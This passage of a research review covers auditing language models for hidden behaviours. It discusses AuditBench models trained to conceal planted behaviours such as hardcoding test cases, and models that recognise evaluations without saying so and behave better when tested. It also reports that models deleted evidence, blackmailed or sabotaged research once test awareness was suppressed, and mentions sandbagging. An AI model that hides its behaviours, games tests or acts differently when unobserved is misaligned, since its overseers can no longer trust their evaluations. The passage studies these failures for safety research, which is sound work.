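An automated attacker then tried to extract confessions, and another model rewrote them to remove anything revealing. Half of the models had supervised training on the rewritten answers. The other half were trained with KTO, which learns from good and bad examples, using the original confessions as the bad ones. The 14 behaviours, two ways of instilling them and two ways of training against confession give 56 models. In their blog post, Sheshadri and colleagues report that document models confessed on about 51% of test prompts before this training and about 2% after KTO. For transcript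 models, the rate fell from about 9% to about 1%.

The 9% suggests that some transcript models had little to suppress. A model can flatter every user without containing any description of itself as a flatterer. Sheshadri and colleagues take the early confessions as a sign that the models are aware of their behaviours, but most transcript models did not confess reliably even then. *Did you lie?* says the evidence for hidden beliefs in other model organisms is weak because their makers checked only that the behaviour appears.

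A model's hidden behaviour can itself be weak. All the Llama models show theirs more strongly than the original Llama does. But *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 of AuditBench's smaller models, built on Qwen 3 14B, and only seven passed. To pass, a model had to show its behaviour on more than half of the prompts meant to trigger it. It also had to show it more often than the original Qwen, by more than 20 percentage points even at the low end of the estimate. The main AuditBench results don't use these models.

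### The investigator and its tools

The auditor is an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. It is told that PRISM-4 has a planted behaviour but not what kind. It investigates until it has written 25,000 tokens, then narrows its findings to at most ten guesses, and another model judges whether any of them captures the behaviour. Each setting has 16 runs on each of 56 models, or 896 in total. Wrong guesses are not penalised, so the success rate counts every run where the answer was on the list, even if the agent would not have picked it out.

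In the default setting, the agent can only chat with the model. The other 12 settings each add a tool, and five of these tools are white-box:

| Tool | Layer | What the agent receives |
|---|---|---|
| Honesty steering | 40 | A steered answer beside the normal one |
| Prefill-derived steering | 40 | A steered answer beside the normal one |
| SAE | 50 | Labels of features active on 50 generic prompts |
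| Logit lens | 50 | Words that the middle layer favours on the same prompts, where they differ most from the final ones |
| Activation oracle | 40 | Descriptions of the activations on the same prompts |

The honesty vector comes from a single contrastive pair of answers to the same prompt. The prompt casts the model as a parenting adviser told to play down signs that a child needs help, and the user asks whether the adviser is designed to dismiss serious concerns. One answer admits this and the other denies it. The researchers take the difference between the two answers' activations at the last token and add 0.75 times this vector at every token.

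The prefill-derived vector is an average over a few pairs of texts. Both texts in a pair begin with the same question, which is followed in one by an opening that invites a confession, such as the start of a debug log, and in the other by a bland offer of help. The researchers add 1.25 times this vector to the model's activations to imitate the effect of prefilling without putting any words into the answer.

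The SAE tool uses 50 prompts, such as questions about what the model is optimising for that users don't know about. At each token, the tool takes the 50 most active features, and Claude Haiku discards those about grammar or formatting. It then scores from 0 to 1 whether the remaining features share a theme, and the tool drops every token that scores below 0.4. Claude Haiku is also instructed to reject themes such as AI systems and their capabilities. This removes a lot of noise, but it could remove evidence of a behaviour such as self-promotion.

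The agent gets the filtered list all at once and can't look up which features are active on a prompt it chooses. In the earlier game with human auditors, one team made progress by looking up the features active on an odd answer. AuditBench therefore tests a fixed SAE report rather than everything an auditor could do with an SAE.

### Activation oracles

An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about activations. Its prompt contains a question and some placeholder tokens. At an early layer, the activation v that the researcher wants to understand is added to the oracle's own activation h at a placeholder:

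h ← h + ‖h‖ · v/‖v‖

The oracle therefore receives its input through a form of steering. The formula rescales v to the length of h, so if h has length 10 and v has length 40, the oracle receives v at a quarter of its length. Rescaling lets the same oracle read activations from different layers.

*Activation Oracles* describes training an oracle on about a million examples. In training, the oracle answers questions about a system prompt it can't see, answers yes-or-no questions about a text, and predicts the words before or after the tokens whose activations it receives. All the training activations come from the original model, but the oracle can also describe fine-tuned versions of it. On the Taboo models, it named the secret word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method. On the encoded instructions, the figures were 59% and 52%.

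An oracle's answer is easier to use than a list of feature labels, but it is generated text and can be fluent but wrong. AuditBench queries the oracle five times at each token with the same question to get a range of descriptions. Even so, Sheshadri and colleagues found some of the answers too general or noisy to guide an investigation.

### Success rates

The strongest tools were black-box tools, which use only prompts and answers. In text completion, the model continues plain text with no chat format. In user sampling, it writes the user's next message. The scaffolded versions of these tools and of prefilling use a helper model that writes 20 or 100 varied inputs, runs them all and gives the agent the results.

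| Setting | Success over all 56 models |
|---|---|
| Chat only (default) | 35.5% |
| Prefilling, user sampling or text completion, without scaffolding | 34.5–35.0% |
| Honesty steering | 22.3% |
| Scaffolded prefilling | 51.6% |
| Scaffolded user sampling | 53.2% |
| Scaffolded text completion | 58.0% |

The figures differ slightly from those in the blog post, which puts the default at about 37%. One reason may be that Sheshadri and colleagues retrained some models and reran the experiments after finding an error in the KTO data. The error had taught those models to add an invented user message to their answers.

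Among the white-box tools, activation oracles and prefill-derived steering did best. SAEs and the logit lens helped little on any kind of model. Steering did better than SAEs when it used one vector and much worse when it used another.

How a model was trained mattered as much as the tool. The easiest models to audit were document models with supervised training against confession. On these, the five white-box tools raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9%. That average includes honesty steering, which scored 11 points below the default, so the other four must have averaged about 51%. On transcript models with the same training, the average changed by less than a point. With KTO training, white-box tools lowered success by 3.5 points on document models and 3.8 on transcript models.

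These averages depend heavily on a few behaviours. There are only 14 models of each kind, so an agent that goes from never finding one behaviour to always finding it gains 7.1 points, which is more than the white-box gain on the easiest models.

The lead of black-box tools also varies with how the models were trained. Scaffolded text completion found 86.6% of the behaviours in document models trained not to confess with supervised training and 82.6% in those trained with KTO, probably because plain text resembles the documents these models were trained on. On KTO transcript models, the hardest to audit, nine of the 12 tools did worse than chat alone, and none beat it by more than 2.1 points.

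White-box tools held up less well than we might have expected, given that the training against confession used prompts and prefilled openings and never penalised a model for what its activations contained. KTO may still have changed how the models represent their behaviours. Alternatively, the tools' settings may have suited KTO models less well, because the researchers tuned them on 12 models that all had supervised training against confession.

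### Finding a topic and finding a behaviour

The best evidence for SAEs comes from a behaviour called Anti-AI Regulation. Models with this behaviour respond sceptically to attempts to regulate AI, but only when a conversation turns to specific legislation. On the document model with supervised training against confession, the agent found the behaviour in one of 16 runs by chatting and in eight of 16 with the SAE. The SAE features concerned AI governance, regulation and criticism of government, so the agent asked about AI policy until the model showed a bias against regulating AI in particular.

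The SAE features revealed the topic, AI legislation, and the agent discovered the model's attitude to it by asking ordinary questions. That was enough here because questions about AI legislation also trigger the behaviour. The features may have been active on generic prompts because narrow fine-tuning can leave traces in unrelated text.

Other tools did better on the same model. The agent succeeded in 14 of 16 runs with activation oracles and in 15 with scaffolded prefilling or scaffolded text completion. The 13 extra successes with activation oracles on this model account for 5.8 points of their average on the easiest group. The researchers had also used this model, along with 11 others, for tuning, so the result may overstate how well the tools would do on a new model.

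Knowing the topic was not enough to expose the Hardcode Test Cases models. Given a programming problem with no solution, these models write code that returns the answers the tests expect and present it as a complete solution. The SAE returned a feature labelled "competitive programming problem input/output format specifications", which is close to the behaviour. But the agents then asked generic questions about puzzles and code. They needed to set an impossible problem with tests attached, and nothing in the label indicated that the problem had to be impossible.

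None of the white-box tools helped with the behaviour that depends on the user being an Anthropic researcher. This behaviour is probably dormant on generic prompts, which contain nothing to trigger it. With scaffolded user sampling, the agent found it in 15 of 16 runs on the document model and 14 of 16 on the transcript model, both of which had supervised training against confession. When the model wrote the user's messages, it invented users who said they worked at Anthropic. This gave the agent the trigger, so it could compare how the model treated people from different companies.

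### When evidence doesn't help the agent

Sheshadri and colleagues also tested the tools without the agent. A classifier that knew the planted behaviour judged whether each tool output would lead an auditor towards that behaviour. Some tools produced good evidence by this standard without making the agent more successful, which they call the tool-to-agent gap.

In two thirds of the runs that offered text completion, the agent never used it. With the plain version of the tool, the agent succeeded only about 15% of the time on the document-model behaviours that the scaffolded version reliably exposes. When it had prefilling, it often wrote openings that the model would probably have produced anyway. Scaffolding helped because the agent no longer had to think of good inputs.

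A tool can also distract the agent from a better approach. One black-box tool provides summaries of conversations held by Petri, an automated auditor that mostly looks for sabotage. Agents that read these summaries questioned the model about a third as often as agents without them, and half of them used those questions to test ideas from the summaries, such as self-preservation. They found excessive deference to users in 41 of 64 runs, up from 17 by default, but found the models' concealed concern for animal welfare in only 37, down from 60. Overall, their success rate fell to 30.9%.

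The agent also misread clear evidence. In one case, the summaries described a model becoming more enthusiastic as a conversation went on, which was the planted behaviour, but the agent mistook it for sycophancy.

Part of the gap comes from how the researchers measured the evidence. A classifier that is given the answer can recognise a clue about test cases, whereas the agent has to work out what the clue means from a huge range of possibilities. A more capable agent might do this better, and Sheshadri and colleagues suggest that the choice of scaffolding may matter less as agents improve. The tools could therefore rank differently with a stronger agent, especially SAEs, whose output needs the most interpretation.

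### False confessions

Honesty steering lowered the agent's success across all four kinds of model. The steered models often admitted to faults they didn't have. The agent saw a harmless unsteered answer beside a steered confession, took the difference as a clue and followed a false lead.

The contrastive pair probably explains this, because its two answers differ both in honesty and in whether the assistant says it was designed to do something bad. With only one pair, averaging can't remove the second difference. In the parenting example the admission is true, because the prompt contains the instructions. The same vector may push another model towards admitting a bad design whether or not it has one.

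The tuning could not have corrected this, because it did not count false confessions. The researchers chose the strength that produced the most evidence of the planted behaviour while keeping the text coherent.

An invented example shows the cost. Suppose a steered model admits to a particular fault 60% of the time if it has that fault and 40% of the time if it doesn't. An agent that starts with 14 equally likely behaviours and hears one admission should then believe it with probability

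0.6 / (0.6 + 13 × 0.4) ≈ 10%

This probability is barely above the initial 7%. If false admissions fell to 5%, it would be 48%. Steering the original Llama with the same vector could help identify false admissions, since any admission that also appears in its answers is probably a product of the steering. The AuditBench tool doesn't provide this check because it shows steered and normal answers from the same model.

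A different honesty vector worked far better. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* built it from 50 scenarios in which the model had made a specific mistake, such as missing a security flaw in a code review. Each scenario paired a response that reported the mistake with one that deflected the user's question. The pairs contrast honest and dishonest accounts of a particular event, rather than a confession and a denial of a hidden design.

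They also steered selectively, changing only activations on the dishonest side of their learned boundary. Let d be the honesty direction, with length one, and m the boundary's position along it. One of their methods makes this change:

h ← h + 2α(m − h·d)d

With α = 1, an activation 3 units below the boundary moves to 3 units above it, and a larger α moves it further.

On AuditBench's document models, agents with this kind of steering found 83% to 91% of the behaviours, compared with 35% to 39% for the original honesty vector and 42% to 44% without steering. The two lower ranges apparently come from an earlier version of AuditBench's results. The failure was therefore specific to AuditBench's honesty vector or the way it was applied. The researchers credit both the new pairs and the selective method, but their AuditBench comparison doesn't separate the two. They did not run the comparison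 on transcript models, which are harder to audit. A success rate based on ten guesses also would not show how many false confessions remained.

In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a small set of extra weights on hundreds of models with known behaviours, to make models describe their own behaviours. They then applied the same weights to AuditBench. With these weights, the agent succeeded 59% of the time, compared with 53% with the next-best tool and 44% with the best white-box tool. The two comparison figures apparently come from earlier AuditBench results.

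In a separate test on Qwen 3 14B, the researchers replaced the extra weights with a single learned vector at one layer. This multiplied the rate of correct self-descriptions by 2.38. The result bears on whether steering releases content or supplies it. Every model received the same vector, so when different models correctly described their different behaviours, at least some of the information must have come from the models themselves.

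This method also produces false reports. When Shenoy and colleagues applied their adapters to models that lacked the behaviours used in training, the models still tended to report having them.

### What circuit tracing might have added

None of the AuditBench tools traced a circuit or copied activations from one run into another. The benchmark therefore compares ways of identifying a behaviour, but not explanations of how a model produces it or avoids admitting it.

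An attribution graph would probably not have helped an agent that had never seen the behaviour, because a graph explains an output the model has already produced. The agent would not have learned from it to mention Anthropic, for example. A graph might have helped once the agent had a suspicious answer. If the answer was a hard-coded solution, a graph could show whether the code came from features for the expected test results or from features for solving the problem. If it was a confession made under steering, a graph could show whether features for the admitted fault contributed or whether the added vector produced the admission by itself.

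Circuit analysis could also help explain why white-box tools did worse on KTO models. If KTO had taught the network to inhibit the features for a behaviour, an SAE could not have detected them. If the features were only outweighed, the problem would be in the filtering or the agent. Researchers would need transcoders that represent the fine-tuned behaviours well, because otherwise important steps could end up in error nodes.

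## Unspoken awareness of being tested

Some of the AuditBench behaviours appear only when something in the conversation triggers them, and a test can itself be a trigger. A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in ordinary use, which makes it look safer than it is. Researchers call this recognition "evaluation awareness" and usually measure it by having another model search the tested model's written reasoning for remarks such as "this looks like a test".

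Models can become better at recognising tests while mentioning them less often. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple et al., 2026) cites a comparison by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. When asked after an interaction whether it had been an evaluation, Claude Opus 4.5 recognised 12.5% of evaluations and Opus 4.6 recognised 45.5%. But the rate at which the models raised the possibility unprompted fell from 11.0% to 2.3%. Even the answer to a direct question is weak evidence that a model had already noticed the test, because the question may have prompted it to notice.

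### Models trained to treat tests differently

In October 2025, Hua, Qin, Marks and Nanda published a study of a model they had trained to write Python type hints when it thinks it is being evaluated and to leave them out in deployment (ordinary use). Type hints are optional notes in code that state what kind of value a variable holds. The model also learned to treat any dealings with a fictional company as an evaluation, so the researchers could mark a prompt as a test by mentioning the company. When they steered the model to act as if it were deployed, it used fewer type hints.

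Their steering vector came from 16 contrastive pairs. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) reuses the pairs, one of which contrasts "You are talking to a real user:" with "You are talking to an AI evaluator:". The vector is the usual average difference in activations between the two sides of the pairs, taken at the last token.

Hua and colleagues built the vector from the model as it was before the type-hint training. The model had not yet learned to connect evaluations with type hints, so the vector could not contain that connection.

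The researchers also know how the organism behaves in deployment, because they trained that behavior, so they can check whether steering produces it. When a steered commercial model misbehaves, nobody knows whether it would have done the same in deployment. Because type hints are morally neutral, there is no obvious reason that a vector that made the model less ethical would remove them. A vector that made the model careless might, however, so other controls are still needed.

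*Measuring non-verbalised eval awareness*, a separate study of the type-hint models, found that nearly all the extra type hints in evaluations came with an explicit mention of evaluation, unless the prompt told the model to answer without reasoning. In *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Montoya, Haskins and Adams resampled parts of the reasoning until no such mention remained. One type-hint model still used type hints more often in evaluations, by 7.0%, and a smaller one did so by 65.3%.

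To build a model organism that by default does not mention being tested, Donnelly and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-27B, an open model, on 164,470 invented documents about a family of models that add the sign § to an answer whenever they believe they are being evaluated. Further training removed mentions of evaluations and of the sign from the model's reasoning but kept the sign in its answers. The table shows how often the sign appeared on general-knowledge questions (MMLU), reasoning problems (BBH), harmful requests (HarmBench) and real users' conversations (WildChat). The vector was recomputed from the 16 pairs using the original Qwen.

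| Condition | MMLU | BBH | HarmBench | WildChat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 99.7% | 63.2% | 5.0% | 14.8% |
| Prompt says it is an evaluation | 99.9% | 83.3% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Prompt says it is not an evaluation | 0.1% | 0.9% | 0.0% | 0.2% |
| Steered towards evaluation | 99.9% | 62.6% | 40.8% | 37.5% |
| Steered towards deployment | 90.6% | 37.9% | 0.2% | 0.9% |

A plain statement in the prompt worked better than the steering vector. Steering towards deployment hardly changed the answers to MMLU, whose multiple-choice format makes the test obvious. Telling the model that it was in deployment also had little effect on MMLU (98.3%), perhaps because a deployed model can still face a test.

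The same vector was almost useless for detection. Donnelly and colleagues used it as a probe, just before the model began to reason, to predict which answers would contain the sign. Their measure was the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen answer with the sign scores higher than one without it, where guessing gives 0.5. The vector's median over four datasets was 0.485. The best of ten probes reached 0.661 and activation oracles reached 0.632. The Jacobian lens, which resembles the logit lens but accounts for the average effect of later layers, reached 0.717. None of these methods was reliable on all four datasets. The vector scored 0.931 on BBH, but the first word of the prompt, "Answer" or "Make", predicted the sign even better.

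So a direction can control a behaviour without predicting when the model will produce it. The predictions may have failed partly because a model could recognise the test only while reasoning, but most scores stayed poor later in the reasoning too.

Heidari and colleagues found a similar gap in six open models that nobody had trained to hide anything. In every model, a probe made from the 16 pairs separated benchmark questions from real users' prompts with an AUC above 0.7 at the best layer. The models' answers rarely mentioned being in a test. A cautious judge found no sign of this in at least 93.9% of each model's answers. Across individual prompts, the probe's score was barely related to whether the answer mentioned a test, and in most models the relation was no stronger than for a random direction.

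This doesn't establish that the models recognized the tests without saying so. Benchmark questions and users' messages differ in style and subject, so a probe can separate them even if the model never concludes that one is a test. Donnelly and colleagues added the sign to get around this problem, since it labels what the model did on each prompt instead of where the prompt came from.

### Inhibiting test awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5

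Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, Anthropic found that the model behaved almost perfectly in several tests of misbehaviour, but often said that it was being tested. The *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* describes an attempt to find out how the model would act if it took the scenarios as real.

The researchers first used an SAE trained on a middle layer to compare an early post-training snapshot with the final model, looking for the features whose activation on the tests had grown most. Anthropic labelled the four that stood out "fake or suspicious content", "fictional content and entities", "machine-generated text" and "rationalism and AI safety". On one set of scenarios, the researchers measured activations only on the prompts, so the model's own remarks about tests could not have activated the features.

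They added six more features by less systematic means, such as looking at which features were active when the model mentioned a test. These included "living in a simulation or dream" and "lessons or tests from fate or God". They also made four steering vectors, each from one contrastive pair. Two contrasted testing with no testing, one a fictional scenario with a real one, and one a hypothetical situation with the current one. The researchers subtracted the resulting 14 vectors, one at a time, from the activations at every token.

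The main tests were honeypots, scenarios that give the model a chance to do something wrong. In one, the model can delete evidence of its own misconduct while nobody is logging its actions.

| Scenarios | Mentioned a test, unsteered | Misbehaved, unsteered | Misbehaved, one vector inhibited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypots (100 prompts) | over 80% | 0% | 0% to 8–9%, depending on the vector |
| Research sabotage (50 prompts) | 100% | 0% | up to a few per cent |
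| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% |

On the honeypots, inhibiting any of the 14 vectors made the model mention tests less often, but only some of these interventions led to misbehaviour, mostly at rates of 1% to 5%. As a control, Anthropic subtracted ten random SAE features, which reduced the mentions less and produced no misbehaviour. Even with the most effective vector inhibited, the model misbehaved less often than unsteered Claude Sonnet 4, which misbehaved in about 11% of the honeypots and over 40% of the research sabotage scenarios.

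Anthropic also ran longer conversations in which an automated auditor tried to draw out bad behaviour. Inhibiting either the "fake or suspicious content" feature or the fictional-versus-real vector increased several kinds of bad behaviour more than inhibiting random features did. When it misbehaved, the model mostly went along with harmful instructions and did not pursue aims of its own. Anthropic suspects that recognising a test simply reminds the model of its ethical principles, and found no evidence that the model was trying to fool anyone.

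In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda, a co-author of the type-hint study, says that subtracting the activations for one prompt from those for another worked in this research, while attempts at a near-complete account of the network did not help. He also argues that SAEs are good at suggesting explanations nobody had expected, but do worse than steering vectors and linear probes when the researcher already knows the concept. The system card's results fit the first of these claims about SAEs better than the second. The SAE identified a feature for "fake or suspicious content", a label few people would have chosen for test awareness, and inhibiting that feature was one of the two most effective interventions in the long conversations.

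The problem has continued with later models. Anthropic withheld full results for one set of scenarios from the Claude Haiku 4.5 card, which Willison quotes, because it expected the model to recognise the scenarios even when the model didn't say so. *Igor Ivanov's Shortform*, a forum thread, quotes a later Claude card in which inhibiting one vector increased misbehaviour and random controls had much smaller effects. The audit described in that card also used an activation oracle, which suggested that unspoken awareness was very common. For Claude Sonnet 5, released in June 2026, Anthropic reports significantly more spoken awareness than in earlier models.

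According to Forkast, a trade publication, the evaluator Apollo Research found test awareness in 41.1% of samples from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at high reasoning effort. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability, and that readers should weigh that absence against the findings on evaluation awareness.

### "Testing my abilities" and "testing my limits"

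A model can suspect a test for different reasons, but studies of this kind treat test awareness as one quantity that a vector can raise or lower. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (Zhuang and Aranguri, 2026) distinguishes a model that thinks the user is testing what it can do, such as follow complex instructions, from one that thinks the user is testing what it will refuse to do.

Researchers gave Qwen3-32B 55 harmful requests, chosen because they prompted the most mentions of being tested, and sampled 500 answers to each. When the model mentioned no test, it refused 34.7% of the time. When it thought the user was testing its abilities, it refused 42.6% of the time, and when it thought the user was testing its limits, it refused 79.8% of the time.

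The researchers then steered the model with Hua and colleagues' vector. The table covers only answers that mention a test. Some mention both kinds or neither, so the shares don't add up to 100%.

| Steering | Share about abilities | Share about limits | Complied, if abilities | Complied, if limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.9% | 43.9% | 57.3% | 25.2% |
| Towards awareness | 57.0% | 19.4% | 71.3% | 25.8% |
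| Away from awareness | 18.7% | 37.7% | 59.6% | 36.1% |

Steering towards awareness mostly increased mentions of ability tests, which are associated with compliance. Among unsteered answers that mention exactly one kind of test, compliance works out at roughly 38%. If the share of each kind changed to match the steered answers, but the compliance rate for each kind stayed the same, overall compliance would rise to about 49%. A researcher who expected greater test awareness to make a model more cautious could therefore see it comply more often, even if its response to each kind of test had not changed.

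Zhuang and Aranguri note that steering also changes which answers mention a test, so they can't say whether it turned one kind of awareness into the other. To test the effect of the wording directly, they replaced one sentence of the reasoning in answers that didn't mention a test. Ten of 11 replacements shifted compliance in the predicted direction, but the paper contradicts itself about what that direction was. According to the results section, the ability sentences reduced compliance. According to the discussion, they reduced refusal, which is what we would expect from the rest of the study.

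Researchers also cut the reasoning off just before the sentence about a test and let the model continue. In 66% of cases, it made the same kind of remark again, so the prompt and earlier reasoning seem to have already set up the remark. This affects how to interpret *Verbalised evaluation awareness in language models*, in which adding or removing such remarks changed the answers of eight open models only slightly. Test awareness may have little effect on those models, or it may remain after the remark is removed.

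The model organism that writes § has a related bias. It writes § on the kinds of prompt where the original Qwen comments on a test-like question, but not on those where Qwen comments on the user's intentions. The § is therefore a better label for recognising an exam than for recognising a safety test, and methods that fail to predict it might do better or worse on safety tests.

### A hidden disposition or a disturbed model?

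Suppose a model behaves well until a researcher subtracts a vector for test awareness, and then it deletes the evidence. Subtracting the vector may have made the model take the scenario as real, in which case the result shows what it would do in deployment. Or it may have weakened the model's judgement or changed some other concept that matters for ethics. As with false confessions under honesty steering, researchers can't tell which happened from the steered behaviour alone.

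Anthropic's examples are mixed evidence on whether steering degrades the model's reasoning. In the file-deletion scenario, the unsteered model refused without mentioning a test. The steered model worked through its routine tasks and deleted the files without reasoning about whether it should, which Anthropic acknowledges may be a sign of degraded reasoning. In another scenario, the steered model had not overlooked the rule, since it wrote that it was "explicitly violating the data governance policy" before using private data.

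The random features are evidence against general damage, but they are a limited control. Anthropic gave them the same length as the other SAE features, while the four contrastive vectors varied in length. The researchers also tuned the steering strength to produce the largest visible effects without garbling the text, and the 8–9% figure is the highest among 14 vectors.

A tougher control uses a contrastive pair about something irrelevant. The UK AI Security Institute tried this on GLM-5, a large open model, in a scenario where the model can resort to blackmail. *UK AISI Team Finds Control Steering Vectors Skew GLM-5 Alignment Tests*, a news summary by Smith, describes a vector made from two sentences about putting a book on the top or the bottom shelf. Steering towards the bottom shelf typically led to blackmail, while steering towards the top shelf led the model to say that it was in a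 test and to refrain from blackmail. The effect was about as large as that of Hua and colleagues' vector.

Overlap between directions could explain this. If the network stores concepts in superposition, a vector for shelves will usually have a small component along many unrelated directions. For example, suppose a shelf vector has length 50 and a cosine similarity of 0.1 with a test-awareness direction. Adding it moves the activation by 5 along that direction, and reversing it moves the activation by 5 the other way, which fits the opposite results for the two shelves. If so, the shelf vector may have worked through test awareness, and a vector's label is poor evidence of how it changed the behaviour. According to Smith, the team still thinks Anthropic's experiments probably revealed a real effect.

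Vectors meant to represent testing can also capture other differences, which could affect the results. For example, "real user" and "AI evaluator" differ in whether the other party is human as well as in whether there is a test. In a discussion of *Steering towards automated grading degrades alignment*, one reader suggests that Qwen associates the word "human" with honest and cooperative aims, so steering away from it makes the model behave worse. To separate the effects of two such directions, another reader removed their shared component before steering with each.

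Another check is to compare several vectors for the same concept. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* tried nine ways of making an evaluation-awareness vector for Kimi-K2.5, an open model that often notices tests. Of the four taken from Claude system cards, only the fiction-versus-reality vector changed the model's awareness, and it also changed harmfulness. A new vector could raise or lower awareness, but it reduced harm at every strength. If awareness alone had been holding back harmful behaviour, lowering it with either vector should have increased harm. At least one of the two vectors must therefore affect harm in some other way.

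The most informative control would use prompts that the model already takes as real. A vector that works only by removing test awareness should change little there, because there is little awareness to remove. The quantity of interest is

specific effect = (rise in misbehaviour on recognised tests) − (rise on prompts taken as real)

If misbehaviour rises from 0% to 8% on recognised tests and from 0% to 1% on convincing prompts, 7 points of the increase are specific to recognised tests. If it rises to 8% on both kinds of prompt, the vector is probably harming the model's judgement. Anthropic's financial scenarios come close to this comparison, since the model seldom called them tests and inhibition never made it misbehave. But they cover a different subject from the honeypots, and the model may have recognised more of them as tests than it said.

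Researchers could also avoid steering and make the scenario itself more believable. If the misbehaviour that appeared under steering also appears without it when the cues to a test are gone, disturbance from steering is no longer a plausible explanation. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* found that implausible tasks made models suspicious more than unrealistic settings did, which suggests starting with the task.

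There is less ambiguity when the model is suppressing an ability. Disturbing a model can easily make it do something harmful, but is unlikely to make it solve hard problems by accident. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* reports that steering Llama 3.3 70B with SAE features related to evaluation partly uncovered sandbagging (deliberate underperformance). If steering raises accuracy well above the level reached with random vectors, the model must already have had at least some of the ability.

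A pair of model organisms could also test whether a method reveals misbehaviour or creates it. One would misbehave in deployment but behave well in tests, and the other would behave well in both. A sound method should produce misbehaviour only in the first. Experiments on the organisms that write type hints or § show that steering can change a known response to tests, but neither organism has a matched model with nothing to reveal.

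Anthropic has some evidence from unsteered behaviour. Its researchers sampled ten answers to each of the 100 honeypot prompts from an earlier snapshot of Sonnet 4.5, which still misbehaved sometimes. Among answers that didn't mention a test, the activation of the four SAE features predicted good behaviour slightly better than chance. This suggests that unspoken awareness has some influence at its natural strength, although the features explained only a small part of the variation in behaviour.

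None of these studies traced how recognising a test leads to a refusal, and Anthropic leaves that to future work. An attribution graph of an unsteered refusal could show whether features for fake content feed into features for ethical rules, as Anthropic's explanation implies, or only make the model more likely to remark that the scenario is a test. That remark could still influence the refusal, because the model's earlier words become part of its input. A second graph, of the steered answer, could show whether the subtracted vector acts through the test features or directly on the refusal features.

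Copying natural activations between scenarios would test the same link without extreme steering strengths. A researcher could take the test features' values from a believable version of a scenario and put them into the version the model recognises as a test. If the model then misbehaved, as it did under steering, the case for a hidden disposition would be much stronger. The honeypots, with their instructions, emails and files, are probably too long for attribution graphs, so tracing would have to start with much shorter scenarios.

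## Reports of injected thoughts

When researchers steer a model away from test awareness, they have no record of what the model had noticed beforehand. Concept injection avoids this problem because researchers insert the concept themselves. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) added a concept's vector to a model's activations and asked the model whether it noticed an injected thought. The prompt never mentioned the concept, so a correct answer had to depend on the changed activations.

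For each of 50 words, Lindsey recorded a Claude model's activations after "Tell me about [word]" and subtracted the average for other words to get a vector. He then told the model that a researcher can inject "thoughts" and would do so on half the trials, and asked whether it detected one and what it was about. On injection trials, he added the vector from just before this question until the end of the answer.

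To succeed, the model had to say that it noticed something before naming the concept, and then name the concept correctly. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 did this on about 20% of trials at the best injection strength and layer, which was about two thirds of the way through the network. In 100 trials without an injection, none of the released models claimed to detect one.

Most trials failed, and some of the failures look like suppression. In one trial with the vector for "ocean", the model denied detecting anything and continued, "The ocean remains calm and undisturbed," so the concept was clearly affecting the text. Lindsey allows that something such as an impulse to refuse may sometimes mask detection.

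### Removing the restraint of refusal

In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied this possibility in Gemma 3 27B, an open model with 62 layers. They applied steering, feature dictionaries and circuit analysis to the same behaviour. They use "detection" to mean that the model claims to notice an injection, and "identification" to mean that it names the concept.

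With the standard settings, an injection at layer 37 with strength 4, the model detected 38.2% of injections. Detection rates varied widely among the 500 concepts. The model detected "garlic" every time but never detected "silk" or 62 other concepts. It made no false claims on trials without an injection, though this holds only for prompts numbered "Trial 1" to "Trial 10". The words "Trial 30" reliably made it claim to detect apples.

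Macar and colleagues suspected that learning to refuse had also taught the model to deny having thoughts. They removed part of the refusal direction at every layer, choosing the amounts so that the model would comply with harmful requests and still write coherently. Strong injections made the altered model incoherent, so they compared it with the original at injection strength 2.

| Response at strength 2 | Refusal direction intact | Refusal direction removed |
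|---|---|---|
| Detects an injection that is there | 10.8% | 63.8% |
| Detects it and names the concept | 4.6% | 24.1% |
| Claims an injection that isn't there | 0% | 7.3% |

The false alarms offset only a small part of the gain. If half of all trials contain an injection, about 90% of the altered model's claims to have detected one will be correct. In a simpler version of the test, removing the refusal direction helped all five models at their best settings, by 14.6 to 58.2 points after allowing for false alarms. Removing a random direction mostly didn't help.

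This result is less ambiguous than many steering results because the researchers made the same change on every trial, so the change carried no information about which trials contained an injection. That information must have come from the injection itself, and the unaltered model was failing to report it.

They also trained a single bias vector and added it to the MLP's output at layer 29 on every trial. The training examples covered 400 concepts. Each injection was paired with a confession that named the concept, and each control trial with a denial. On 100 other concepts, the vector raised detection by 74.7 points and detection with correct naming by 54.7 points, with no false alarms.

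Training can add a new ability or release one the model already has. Macar and colleagues think this vector mainly released an existing ability, because it helped even when they injected the concept at a later layer than the vector, and the most effective layers for injection stayed the same.

The vector made the model's answers about injected thoughts shorter and more assertive, and a logit lens showed that it promoted "YES" in layers 33 to 36. It did not make the model more forthcoming in general. The model recognised 16.1% of the answers that the researchers had written for it, down from 36.3%. On hard science questions, it admitted that a hint had changed its answer in 19.4% of cases, down from 44.6%. An auditor who trained such a vector on one kind of confession could therefore make other self-reports less reliable.

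### Evidence carriers and gates

To find what normally suppresses the reports, Macar and colleagues returned to the unaltered chat model and injected concepts at strength 4. They reset the output of one MLP at a time to its average without an injection. Resetting layer 45 had the largest effect, lowering detection from 39.0% to 24.2%. It was also the only component whose output significantly raised detection when they copied it from an injected run into a normal one. Resetting whole attention layers had little effect.

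They then used transcoders to split the MLP computations into features, and scored each feature by how it affects the choice between the two answers:

score(f) = a(f) × d(f)·(u(Yes) − u(No))

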